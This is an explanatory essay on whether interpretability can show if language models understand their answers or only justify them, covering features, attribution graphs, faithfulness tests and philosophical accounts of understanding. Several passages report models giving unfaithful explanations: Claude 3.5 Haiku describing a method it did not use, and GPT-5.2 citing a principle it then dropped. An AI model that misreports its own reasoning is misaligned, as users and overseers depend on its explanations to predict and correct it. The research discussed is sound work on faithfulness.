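# Using interpretability to tell AI systems that understand their answers from systems that only justify them

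## What it means to justify an answer and to understand it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can give a fluent and often good reason for almost any answer, but the reason may have had nothing to do with how the model reached the answer, and the model may not understand the subject at all. Interpretability researchers hope to find out whether the model used the reason it gave, and whether it understands the subject, by examining the computation directly.

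Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case and must decide how far to trust the unusual diagnosis it gives. The model's score on a medical benchmark helps only a little, because she consulted it about a case unlike the usual ones. She wants to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected or is merely repeating medical language. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what would settle that. Some hold that understanding a subject consists in what a system can do with it. Others hold that it depends on the system's internal organisation, and sceptics doubt that current interpretability methods can settle the question.

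### From text to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Developers train the model to predict the next token by adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions improve, but nobody programs how it predicts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that knowing the training task reveals little about how a model performs it. A model could achieve some accuracy by tallying which words tend to follow which, but it could also form something closer to concepts and rules.

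The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which combine the information already at a position and retrieve associated facts. Both add their results to the list, so later layers can still use what earlier ones contributed. An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final layer's activation.

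Queloz and Beckmann compare a model's processing to a jury that deliberates in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes on a shared table, adds its own and goes home. Nobody presides and some jurors are much better than others, but the last panel still has to return a single verdict. The panels stand for layers and the notes for the information in the activations. The comparison helps correct the idea that the answer must be decided at one spot in the model.

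A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes as its reasoning before it gives an answer. Each token becomes input for the next run of the model, so a chain of thought can help the model by giving it more steps of computation and a record of intermediate results. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus called the science of what these texts amount to "far from settled", two months after a reasoning model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

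When a user asks a model to justify an answer it has already given, producing the explanation means running the model again, as Sarkar (2024) observes in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, gets "Paris", and then asks why. The input now contains the question, the answer and the request for reasons, and the model computes what text is likely to follow. It would produce some justification whether the original answer came from a stored fact or a lucky guess. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the thing they explain. He concludes that they cannot reflect the process behind the answer, since the model has no access to a record of that process.

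That conclusion is too strong, because attention heads read internal states from earlier positions as well as the words there, so traces of the first computation can reach the second. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, that a model trained to describe parts of its own internal workings generally learned to do so better than a different model learned to describe them. Sarkar's argument still supports the narrower but important claim that nothing in the ordinary process guarantees a connection between the reason and the answer. Researchers therefore have to demonstrate case by case that a model's statement about its own state is a *grounded self-report*, meaning that it is caused by that state and not guessed from general knowledge.

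### Reading and changing the computation

A model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so most single neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features* rather than starting with neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a recognisable concept or property. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

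The best-known feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers at Anthropic found it in one of the company's earlier Claude models, and Beckmann and Queloz use it to explain the conditions a feature must meet for its label to be correct. It must be active when the bridge comes up, whether in a photograph or in text in any language. It must reach its highest values only for this bridge, or it might stand for bridges or landmarks in general. The model must also use the feature. To check this, the Anthropic researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

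Forcing a feature up in this way is an *intervention*, in which a researcher changes an activation or feature to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. Interventions show more than the main alternative, a *probe*, which is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes could read a model's final answer from its activations before the model had written any of its reasoning. This showed only that the activations already contained the answer. When the experimenters pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the model changed its answer, which was stronger evidence that the model used the information.

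A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that carry out one computation, and an *attribution graph* is a diagram of which features contributed to which, and to the output, on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. They first built a substitute network with 30 million features that imitates the original model using parts a person can interpret. For a given prompt, they traced how much each active feature added to later ones, discarded the minor contributions and grouped features with similar meanings. Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by intervening on the original.

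Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the sentence. The graph showed the two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that pushes the model to name a capital. The Texas features and this group together favoured "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that pushes towards a capital, the model named things that were not capitals.

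In the most telling test, the researchers turned down the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and turned up California features taken from a parallel prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". A memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not produce that result. But the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps, so the model was both reasoning and using a memorised shortcut.

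Other researchers have since found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, as *ADAG* (2026) notes, so the result is not unique to Claude. But it is a favourable case, since Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), making sense of a graph took a few hours of human effort at the time, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

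### Faithfulness and understanding

With these tools, we can ask whether the reason a model gives for an answer is the reason it reached that answer. The stated reason need not mention activations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that people don't report on their neurons when they explain what they said. They explain it in terms of content, and that explanation can be true or false. A *faithful explanation* names what actually produced the answer. A *post-hoc justification* gives a reason for an answer that was reached in some other way. When a model has already fixed its answer and works backwards to write steps that lead to it, this is usually called *motivated reasoning*.

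All of these terms concern the link between a reason and an answer. They don't cover whether the computation behind the answer captures the subject, which is what people usually want to know when they ask if a system understands. Justifying an answer and understanding it are easy to confuse because they tend to go together in people. Someone who can explain a procedure well can usually carry it out, and by the method they describe. Queloz and Beckmann argue that it is risky to infer the same of language models, which may use separate mechanisms to explain a procedure and to carry it out.

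An invented example helps distinguish justifying an answer from understanding it. High tide at a harbour came at noon today, and someone asks four systems when tomorrow's midday high tide will come. All four answer 12:50, which is about right.

| System | How it gets 12:50 | Reason it gives | Is the reason faithful? | Does the computation capture tides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calculates that the Moon moves along its orbit while the Earth turns, so the harbour needs some 50 extra minutes to line up with it again | The Moon's motion | Yes | Yes |
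| B | Makes the same calculation as A | "It is in the harbour's tide table" | No | Yes |
| C | Copies the time from a stored tide table | "It is in the harbour's tide table" | Yes | No |
| D | Copies the time from a stored tide table | The Moon's motion | No | No |

A and D give the same answer and the same reason, word for word, and so do B and C, so this one exchange is not enough to tell A from D or B from C. D is the case that worries people, because its explanation is correct and could come from a textbook, but played no part in producing the answer. C is shallow but honest, and a user who knows that it works from a table knows not to ask it about a harbour the table leaves out. Something like B does happen, though it may look perverse. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers by a method of its own but, when asked, describes the one taught in schools.

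Further questions would help to some extent. A should be able to answer a question about an imaginary planet with a faster moon, while D may not. But the questioner would then learn what D can do with a new problem, which is not quite the same as learning how it got 12:50.

Real systems will rarely fit neatly into one row of the table. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation for its answer were that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, the explanation would be partly faithful, because it would include one of the two paths that led to the answer but leave out the shortcut.

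### The table and the formula

The tide example took for granted that copying from a table falls short of understanding. That needs an argument, and Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, show what the argument turns on. They imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite list of observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes the distance from a formula:

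d = ½ × g × t²

Here *t* is the time in seconds and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula gives 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 metres for three. It ignores air resistance, so it can be inaccurate for real objects, while LOOK-UP's entries include the effect of air if they come from real measurements. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

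Two imaginary scientists accept all of these facts and still disagree. Dr Benchmark holds that test performance is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence and prefers EQUATION, because the formula captures something about the process that generated the data. More testing of the same kind would not settle this, because they disagree about what constitutes understanding and what is only evidence for it. Chen and colleagues distinguish two families of answer to that question.

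On a *model-based account*, understanding something means having the right internal representations or algorithms for it. ("Model" here means a model of the subject, as a map is a model of a city.) EQUATION represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not, so EQUATION counts as understanding better, regardless of their scores. On an *ability-based account*, understanding something means being able to do certain things with it, such as make predictions or answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

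Someone who holds an ability-based account need not agree with Dr Benchmark. When asked how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP has no answer if its table lists only whole seconds. They can count this failure to generalise against LOOK-UP and reach Dr Decode's verdict without examining its internals. The two accounts then agree about which system understands but disagree about why. On the ability-based account, the failure at 2.5 seconds is itself the lack of understanding, while on the other account it is a symptom of something missing inside the system.

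The ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding differ on more unusual cases. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a system that imitates intelligence using enormous look-up tables. If the tables covered every question anyone would ask, the system would pass every performance test, and a defender of the ability-based account would have to say what, if anything, was missing. The model-based account has trouble with the opposite case, where the right representation is present but the ability is unreliable. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

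Both accounts are also hard to test. On a model-based account, researchers have to specify which internal properties count, and the methods for detecting those properties work only under limited conditions. An ability-based account requires inferring a general ability from a finite set of observed answers, and scores become poor evidence once developers optimise for the test.

Chen and colleagues recommend stating any claim about understanding in the form "S understands T" and specifying both S and T exactly. S might be a whole class of systems, one trained model, a trained model with access to tools, or a model and a person working together. If a model solves logic problems only when a human prompts it step by step, the understanding may belong to the model and the human together. T should be equally specific, because good predictions about falls in a vacuum might justify saying that EQUATION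 understands those falls, but not that it understands parachutes.

They also discuss two requirements that some people would add to either account. The first is that the system must have acquired its representations or abilities through the right kind of contact with the subject. The second is that it must have subjective experience, because, on this view, someone who has never felt grief cannot fully understand a grieving person. Interpretability can do little to test either requirement. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and would have ended up in the same internal state after talking to a different, similar Alex. If it understands only the Alex it met, inspecting its activations could not reveal that. There is also no widely accepted way to measure subjective experience.

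Faithfulness does not depend on which account of understanding is right, because whether the Moon's motion figured in the computation behind "12:50" is a causal question. Whether system D understands tides does depend on the account. Some ability-based accounts include evaluating competing explanations among the relevant abilities, and on those D might deserve some credit if it could also tell a good explanation of the tides from a bad one. A defender of the model-based account would first ask whether D ever uses the explanation it recites to compute anything.

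### People who misreport their reasons

Psychologists documented unfaithful explanations long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people often cannot say what influenced their judgements, and added small experiments of their own. In one, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked for their reasons, no one mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

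In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of them chosen to prime a later answer. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never offered them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the cues, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports matched the real effects poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported one than the cue could have affected.

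Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this position consult a general theory of what causes what and report whatever seems plausible, rather than looking inward. On this view, their reports are accurate by a kind of luck when the real cause is noticeable and is something people would expect to matter.

Choice blindness experiments study the problem in single decisions. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that everybody cited Nisbett and Wilson but nobody was continuing their research, and offered the method as a remedy. They had introduced it a year earlier in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter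 used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only in a later interview, they noticed at most 26%. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% at the time. Raters who did not know which faces had been swapped found the reasons for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices. Some reasons cited features that only the wrong face had. Others still fitted the original choice, as when a participant who was shown a solemn face after a swap explained the choice by saying that the woman had smiled. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that people had seen the swap and were afraid to mention it.

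These results are weak evidence of how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong (though they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect). A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stocking study tested knowledge of what caused a decision, not awareness of the decision process itself. A shopper could be right that she compared the fabrics one by one but wrong about what caused her to choose one. More recent experiments are also more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen.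 The researchers compared each report with the decision process they inferred from the person's choices using a computational analysis. Morris presents the results as a challenge to the classic view that people have little insight into how they decide.

The experiments show even less about human understanding, because hardly any of them tested it. There is no right answer when people choose between identical stockings or say which of two faces they prefer. The closest to a test is an older study by the psychologist Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. Maier's subjects had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it as it came near. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even under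 persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirled on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead. The subjects who failed to credit the real hint had still solved the problem, and presumably knew why a pendulum works. They were wrong only about where the idea had come from, which puts them roughly in the position of system B. If that mistake doesn't show that they failed to understand their solution, an unfaithful explanation from a language model doesn't by itself show that the model fails to understand its answer.

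It is uncertain how far the parallel goes. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares model explanations with the confabulations of certain brain-damaged patients, who sincerely give false reasons for what they did, but suggests only that the two may share a structure. The experimental method is easier to transfer to models. Maier knew what had helped his subjects because he had supplied it himself. Researchers do much the same with language models in *hint tests*. They ask a question with and without a planted hint to see whether the hint changes the answer and whether the model's explanation mentions this. They can also change the suspected cause inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

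## The view that understanding shows in what a system can do

Teachers cannot inspect a pupil's brain, so they set problems, ask for explanations and vary the question to see whether the pupil can still cope. On an ability-based account, these methods test understanding directly, because understanding consists in being able to cope. Chen and colleagues find a precedent in Ludwig Wittgenstein, who identified the meaning of a word with its use. On that view, someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, whatever is going on in their head.

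*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) similarly argues that because language models have learned to use language, it is hard to maintain that they don't understand it at all, even if they understand it differently from people. It also rejects some of the tests that critics set, such as one in which a model must pretend that "glart" means both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing. Many competent speakers might struggle with this puzzle, which tests reasoning about language more than using it.

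### Which abilities count

The philosopher Alison Hills proposed a list of abilities in *Understanding Why* (2016). Take the fact that a steel bridge is longer in summer, and the reason, which is that heat expands steel. On Hills's account, someone who understands why the bridge lengthens believes both of these things and can, in suitable circumstances:

- follow another person's explanation of it;
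- explain it in their own words;
- infer from the heat that the bridge will lengthen;
- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as a railway line;
- give heat as the reason when told that the bridge has lengthened;
- give the right reason in a similar case, such as a power line that sags on a hot day.

A child told by a parent that heat lengthens bridges may know why a bridge lengthens but be able to do little else on the list, so Hills separates understanding why from knowing why. A system that could only justify its answers would also fall short, because half of the list does not involve giving reasons.

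Hills regards these abilities as a kind of know-how. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, agrees that they are part of understanding but argues that they are the same cognitive abilities that come with ordinary knowledge of facts, not practical skills. The dispute makes little difference to how to test a machine, since both views require it to be able to do the things on the list.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) explains why the similar cases matter. Woodward holds that a good explanation lets people answer "what if things had been different?" questions. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand will not bring one. Someone who has only noticed that the two go together will predict storms well until somebody tampers with the barometer, while someone who knows that low air pressure causes both can also predict what would happen after the tampering.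 A tester therefore has to ask about changes that the system has not seen, because good predictions in ordinary cases are not enough to show understanding.

Robert Brandom gives justification a larger role. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things. Both respond reliably to the colour, but the person can also conclude that the thing is coloured and not green, and can say what would count for or against the report. For Brandom, grasping a concept means mastering these inferential connections, and people exercise that mastery by giving and asking for reasons.

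If this is right, justifying is part of understanding, and a reason can show understanding even if it came after the answer. A mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it a week later. The proof is a post-hoc justification of the guess, but it isn't a sign that she fails to understand the theorem. Brandom adds that anyone who offers a reason is committed to what follows from it. A model that defends one verdict with a principle but ignores that principle in the next case has produced the words of a reason without taking on that commitment.

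Ability-based accounts also give a sensible verdict on systems that contain information but don't act on it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on patient cases written by physicians. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, a probe of the model's activations would rank the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first to get a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, but this is a mistake because the two figures measure different things. Still, a nurse who relied on the answers would miss more than half of the hazards, and the information in the activations wouldn't help her.

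### Friedman and Duede's case for behaviour

Hills's account includes belief as well as ability, and it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks interpretability should try to find out. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues for interpreting AI systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire, since this is how we explain people. Friedman and Duede reply in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that the usual internal methods are too fragile to support claims about such attitudes.

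Researchers look for beliefs in an AI system by listing the marks of belief, then searching for an internal state that has them. On one list, the state must usually be true, fit with other states of its kind, occur across many topics and guide what the system does. The usual tool is a probe trained on sentences labelled true or false. But a probe that sorts the sentences correctly may be detecting something other than truth, such as whether experts widely believe a sentence, which would fit most of the same labels. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, though later work overcame many of these problems.

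Better probes would not remove Friedman and Duede's main worry, which is that a state could have every mark on the list and still be acceptance rather than belief. Philosophers use "acceptance" to mean treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. The marks on the list could fit either state, because belief and acceptance both guide action and can both occur across topics. We tell them apart by observing someone in different situations. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on the stakes.

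They conclude that claims about a model's mind must rest on its behaviour in varied settings. They accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, but not as "the whole or even the largest part of the story". They borrow an analogy from neuroscience, in which nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Scientists had to see birds fly before they could ask what feathers contribute.

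The argument shows that a probe run on one fixed set of sentences cannot establish belief, but not that the missing evidence must come from behaviour alone. A researcher could change the evidence given to the system or raise the stakes, and record its activations along with its answers. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself, which is a reason to expect slow progress but not failure. Their objections to claims about belief also apply mainly to probes. Interventions, such as swapping Texas for California in the Dallas example, already test whether an internal state guides the output.

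Behavioural evidence has gaps too. Friedman and Duede cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models answered questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and also chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about the topic, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without mentioning beliefs. That makes it useful to people who need to predict a model's behaviour, but it doesn't address Chalmers's question.

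Their most practical recommendation is to use *severe tests*, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a system that lacked the ability would almost certainly fail it. Testers can make a test more severe by varying the prompt's wording, the model's instructions, its tools and the conversation so far. Asking for a definition is not a severe test, because a model could have memorised one.

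### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation ought to help people predict what the model will do in other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this into a measure called *counterfactual simulatability*. A person reads a question with the model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a related question. A good explanation should be precise, meaning the predictions people base on it are correct, and general, meaning it lets them predict the answers to new questions.

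In the tide example, system D copied its answer from a table but cited the Moon's motion, so a reader who believed this explanation would wrongly expect it to work for a harbour missing from the table. System B calculated its answer but cited a table, so a reader would wrongly expect it to fail for the same harbour. A tester could therefore detect both false explanations without examining the systems' internals, but only by testing them on such a harbour.

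Early results were discouraging. According to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), the 2023 work found that people thought the explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation seemed did not correlate with how well people could predict the model's behavior.

Readers can also predict many answers from their own knowledge, without any help from the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with a measure they call normalised simulatability gain:

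gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%, which is the share of its errors that the explanations removed.

Whether an explanation helps a reader predict a model's other answers depends on which new questions are chosen. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader also needs to know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, even if the explanation is entirely faithful. Mayne and Kang's team avoided this problem by using pairs of similar records from real datasets. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as whether a patient has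 heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a record that differed in at most two respects.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. But about 6% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. On Brandom's view, this reversal counts heavily against the stated reason, and discovering it didn't require inspecting the model's activations.

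Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The gain from the models' own explanations was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 31.7% with the substitutes and 35.9% with the models' own explanations. Most of what helped the predictors could therefore come from another model with no access to the first one's computation, so a model can score well even if much of its explanation is post-hoc justification.

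Explanations may help people predict a model's answers less than they help other models do so. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer had predicted an answer correctly, but then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. AI judges in the same study gained about 15 to 30 percentage points on average, so results from AI predictors are a poor guide to how explanations affect people's predictions.

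Two more recent papers test whether models can predict their own behavior. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models did this more reliably. When prompts guided the models with rationales, the edits were smaller and matched human judgements better, but they were less likely to change the decision. The explanations therefore looked better but were less faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and the improvement carried over to hint tests. The paper does not claim that the models do this by introspection. On an ability-based account, they have gained a relevant ability whether or not they introspect, but the result doesn't show that their statements are grounded self-reports.

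### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They first explain that exams can test people with a small sample of questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

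The study formally defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, with *f\** as the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from *f\**. The name comes from the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. If models can misunderstand in ways that people never do, passing a human exam is much weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

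The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept by classifying examples, producing new ones or editing examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% when editing them. They got about 28% of the classifications wrong, which the researchers reported as 55% because they doubled the error rate so that guessing would count as 100%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

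In a further test, models produced an example or non-example of a concept and later judged their own answers. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can judge consistently and still apply a concept badly.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study had no human comparison group. The missing comparison group is a serious gap, because Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no human would show this pattern of errors. They give examples of mistakes that they think people who understood the concepts would not make, but they did not measure how often people make them. The post also complains that doubling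 the scores makes them look worse, though it wrongly halves the scores for producing and editing examples too. A different objection is that giving a correct definition is too easy a test of understanding. The researchers checked this by also requiring some correct classifications, and found that success on further questions rose only modestly.

All seven models in the study are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on newer ones. Models that can write computer-checked proofs must be able to apply many of the mathematical definitions they state, so the gap has probably narrowed at least in mathematics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out the right algorithm but makes mistakes when it carries out the steps itself. The remedy is to have another program run the algorithm, and the ability then belongs to the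 model and the program together.

These results are consistent with the ability-based account, since stating a definition is only one ability among several, but they count against inferring the other abilities from that one.

### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's look-up machine is the main objection to the account. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing. There are finitely many, because a keyboard has finitely many keys and a person can press only so many in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster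 and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

Asking about new cases exposed LOOK-UP and would expose any table with gaps, but Block has stipulated that his table has none. A judge could expose his machine by talking past the hour, but Block could reply by imagining a longer table.

A better reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If a conversation is only 100 words long and each word has ten sensible choices, there are 10^100 possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Stuart Shieber uses this kind of argument in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) to conclude that a machine of any physically possible size that passes a long enough test must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block had anticipated the point about size. Both can be right, because Block was arguing about what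 intelligence is, for which an imaginary counterexample is enough, while Shieber's argument concerns what we may infer about real machines.

Defenders can also question the intuition that the machine understands nothing. Our sense of what a list can do comes from ordinary lists, and may be unreliable for one too big to fit in the universe. This is possible but uncomfortable to rely on, because we know exactly how the machine works and nothing in the search depends on what the sentences mean. Defenders could instead say that an ability counts only if the system works out its answers rather than retrieving them. That excludes Block's machine, but it is a condition on how the system computes, so it gives up the claim that abilities alone are enough.

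For a doctor who consults a real model, a partial table is a more realistic worry than a complete one. The model may retrieve answers to familiar questions and use a cruder method for the rest. Passing severe tests makes this less likely, but testers can ask only finitely many questions, and they may not know which ones resemble the training data. Whether the model will answer correctly in the doctor's unusual case depends on how it produced its earlier correct answers.

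## The view that understanding lies in how a system computes

People who hold a model-based account would therefore ask how the doctor's model got its earlier answers right. A model that worked from a representation of how the disease produces its symptoms can apply that representation to an unusual patient. One that matched phrases in the notes to phrases from its training data may go wrong when the phrases are unfamiliar. On this account, only the first model understands the disease, even if both score the same on every benchmark.

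Beckmann and Queloz defend a version of this view for language models. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they quote Wittgenstein's phrase "seeing connections". Both sides of the debate cite Wittgenstein in support. If the idea is right, researchers can look for these connections inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz do so at three levels: a concept connects the many ways one thing can appear, a fact connects concepts, and a principle connects facts.

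### Concepts

Nobody programs concepts into a language model, but training rewards any distinction that helps it predict the next token. A text may name the Golden Gate Bridge, call it San Francisco's most famous landmark or describe it in Greek. Similar information tends to follow in each case, so a model predicts better if it treats these descriptions alike. It also predicts better if it distinguishes this bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge, but it will not learn a distinction that never improves its predictions.

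In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for such concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a much longer list of numbers. A penalty during training keeps almost all of those numbers at or near zero for any given text. Each number is a candidate feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that raise it most. They found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

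That feature shows why correlation is not enough. It responded to the bridge in both text and images, and more strongly than to any other landmark, but it could still have been a by-product. A computer's fan gets louder when the processor works harder, yet the processor doesn't use the noise to compute anything. Forcing the feature up ruled this out, because Claude then brought conversations on any topic back to the bridge and claimed to be the bridge itself.

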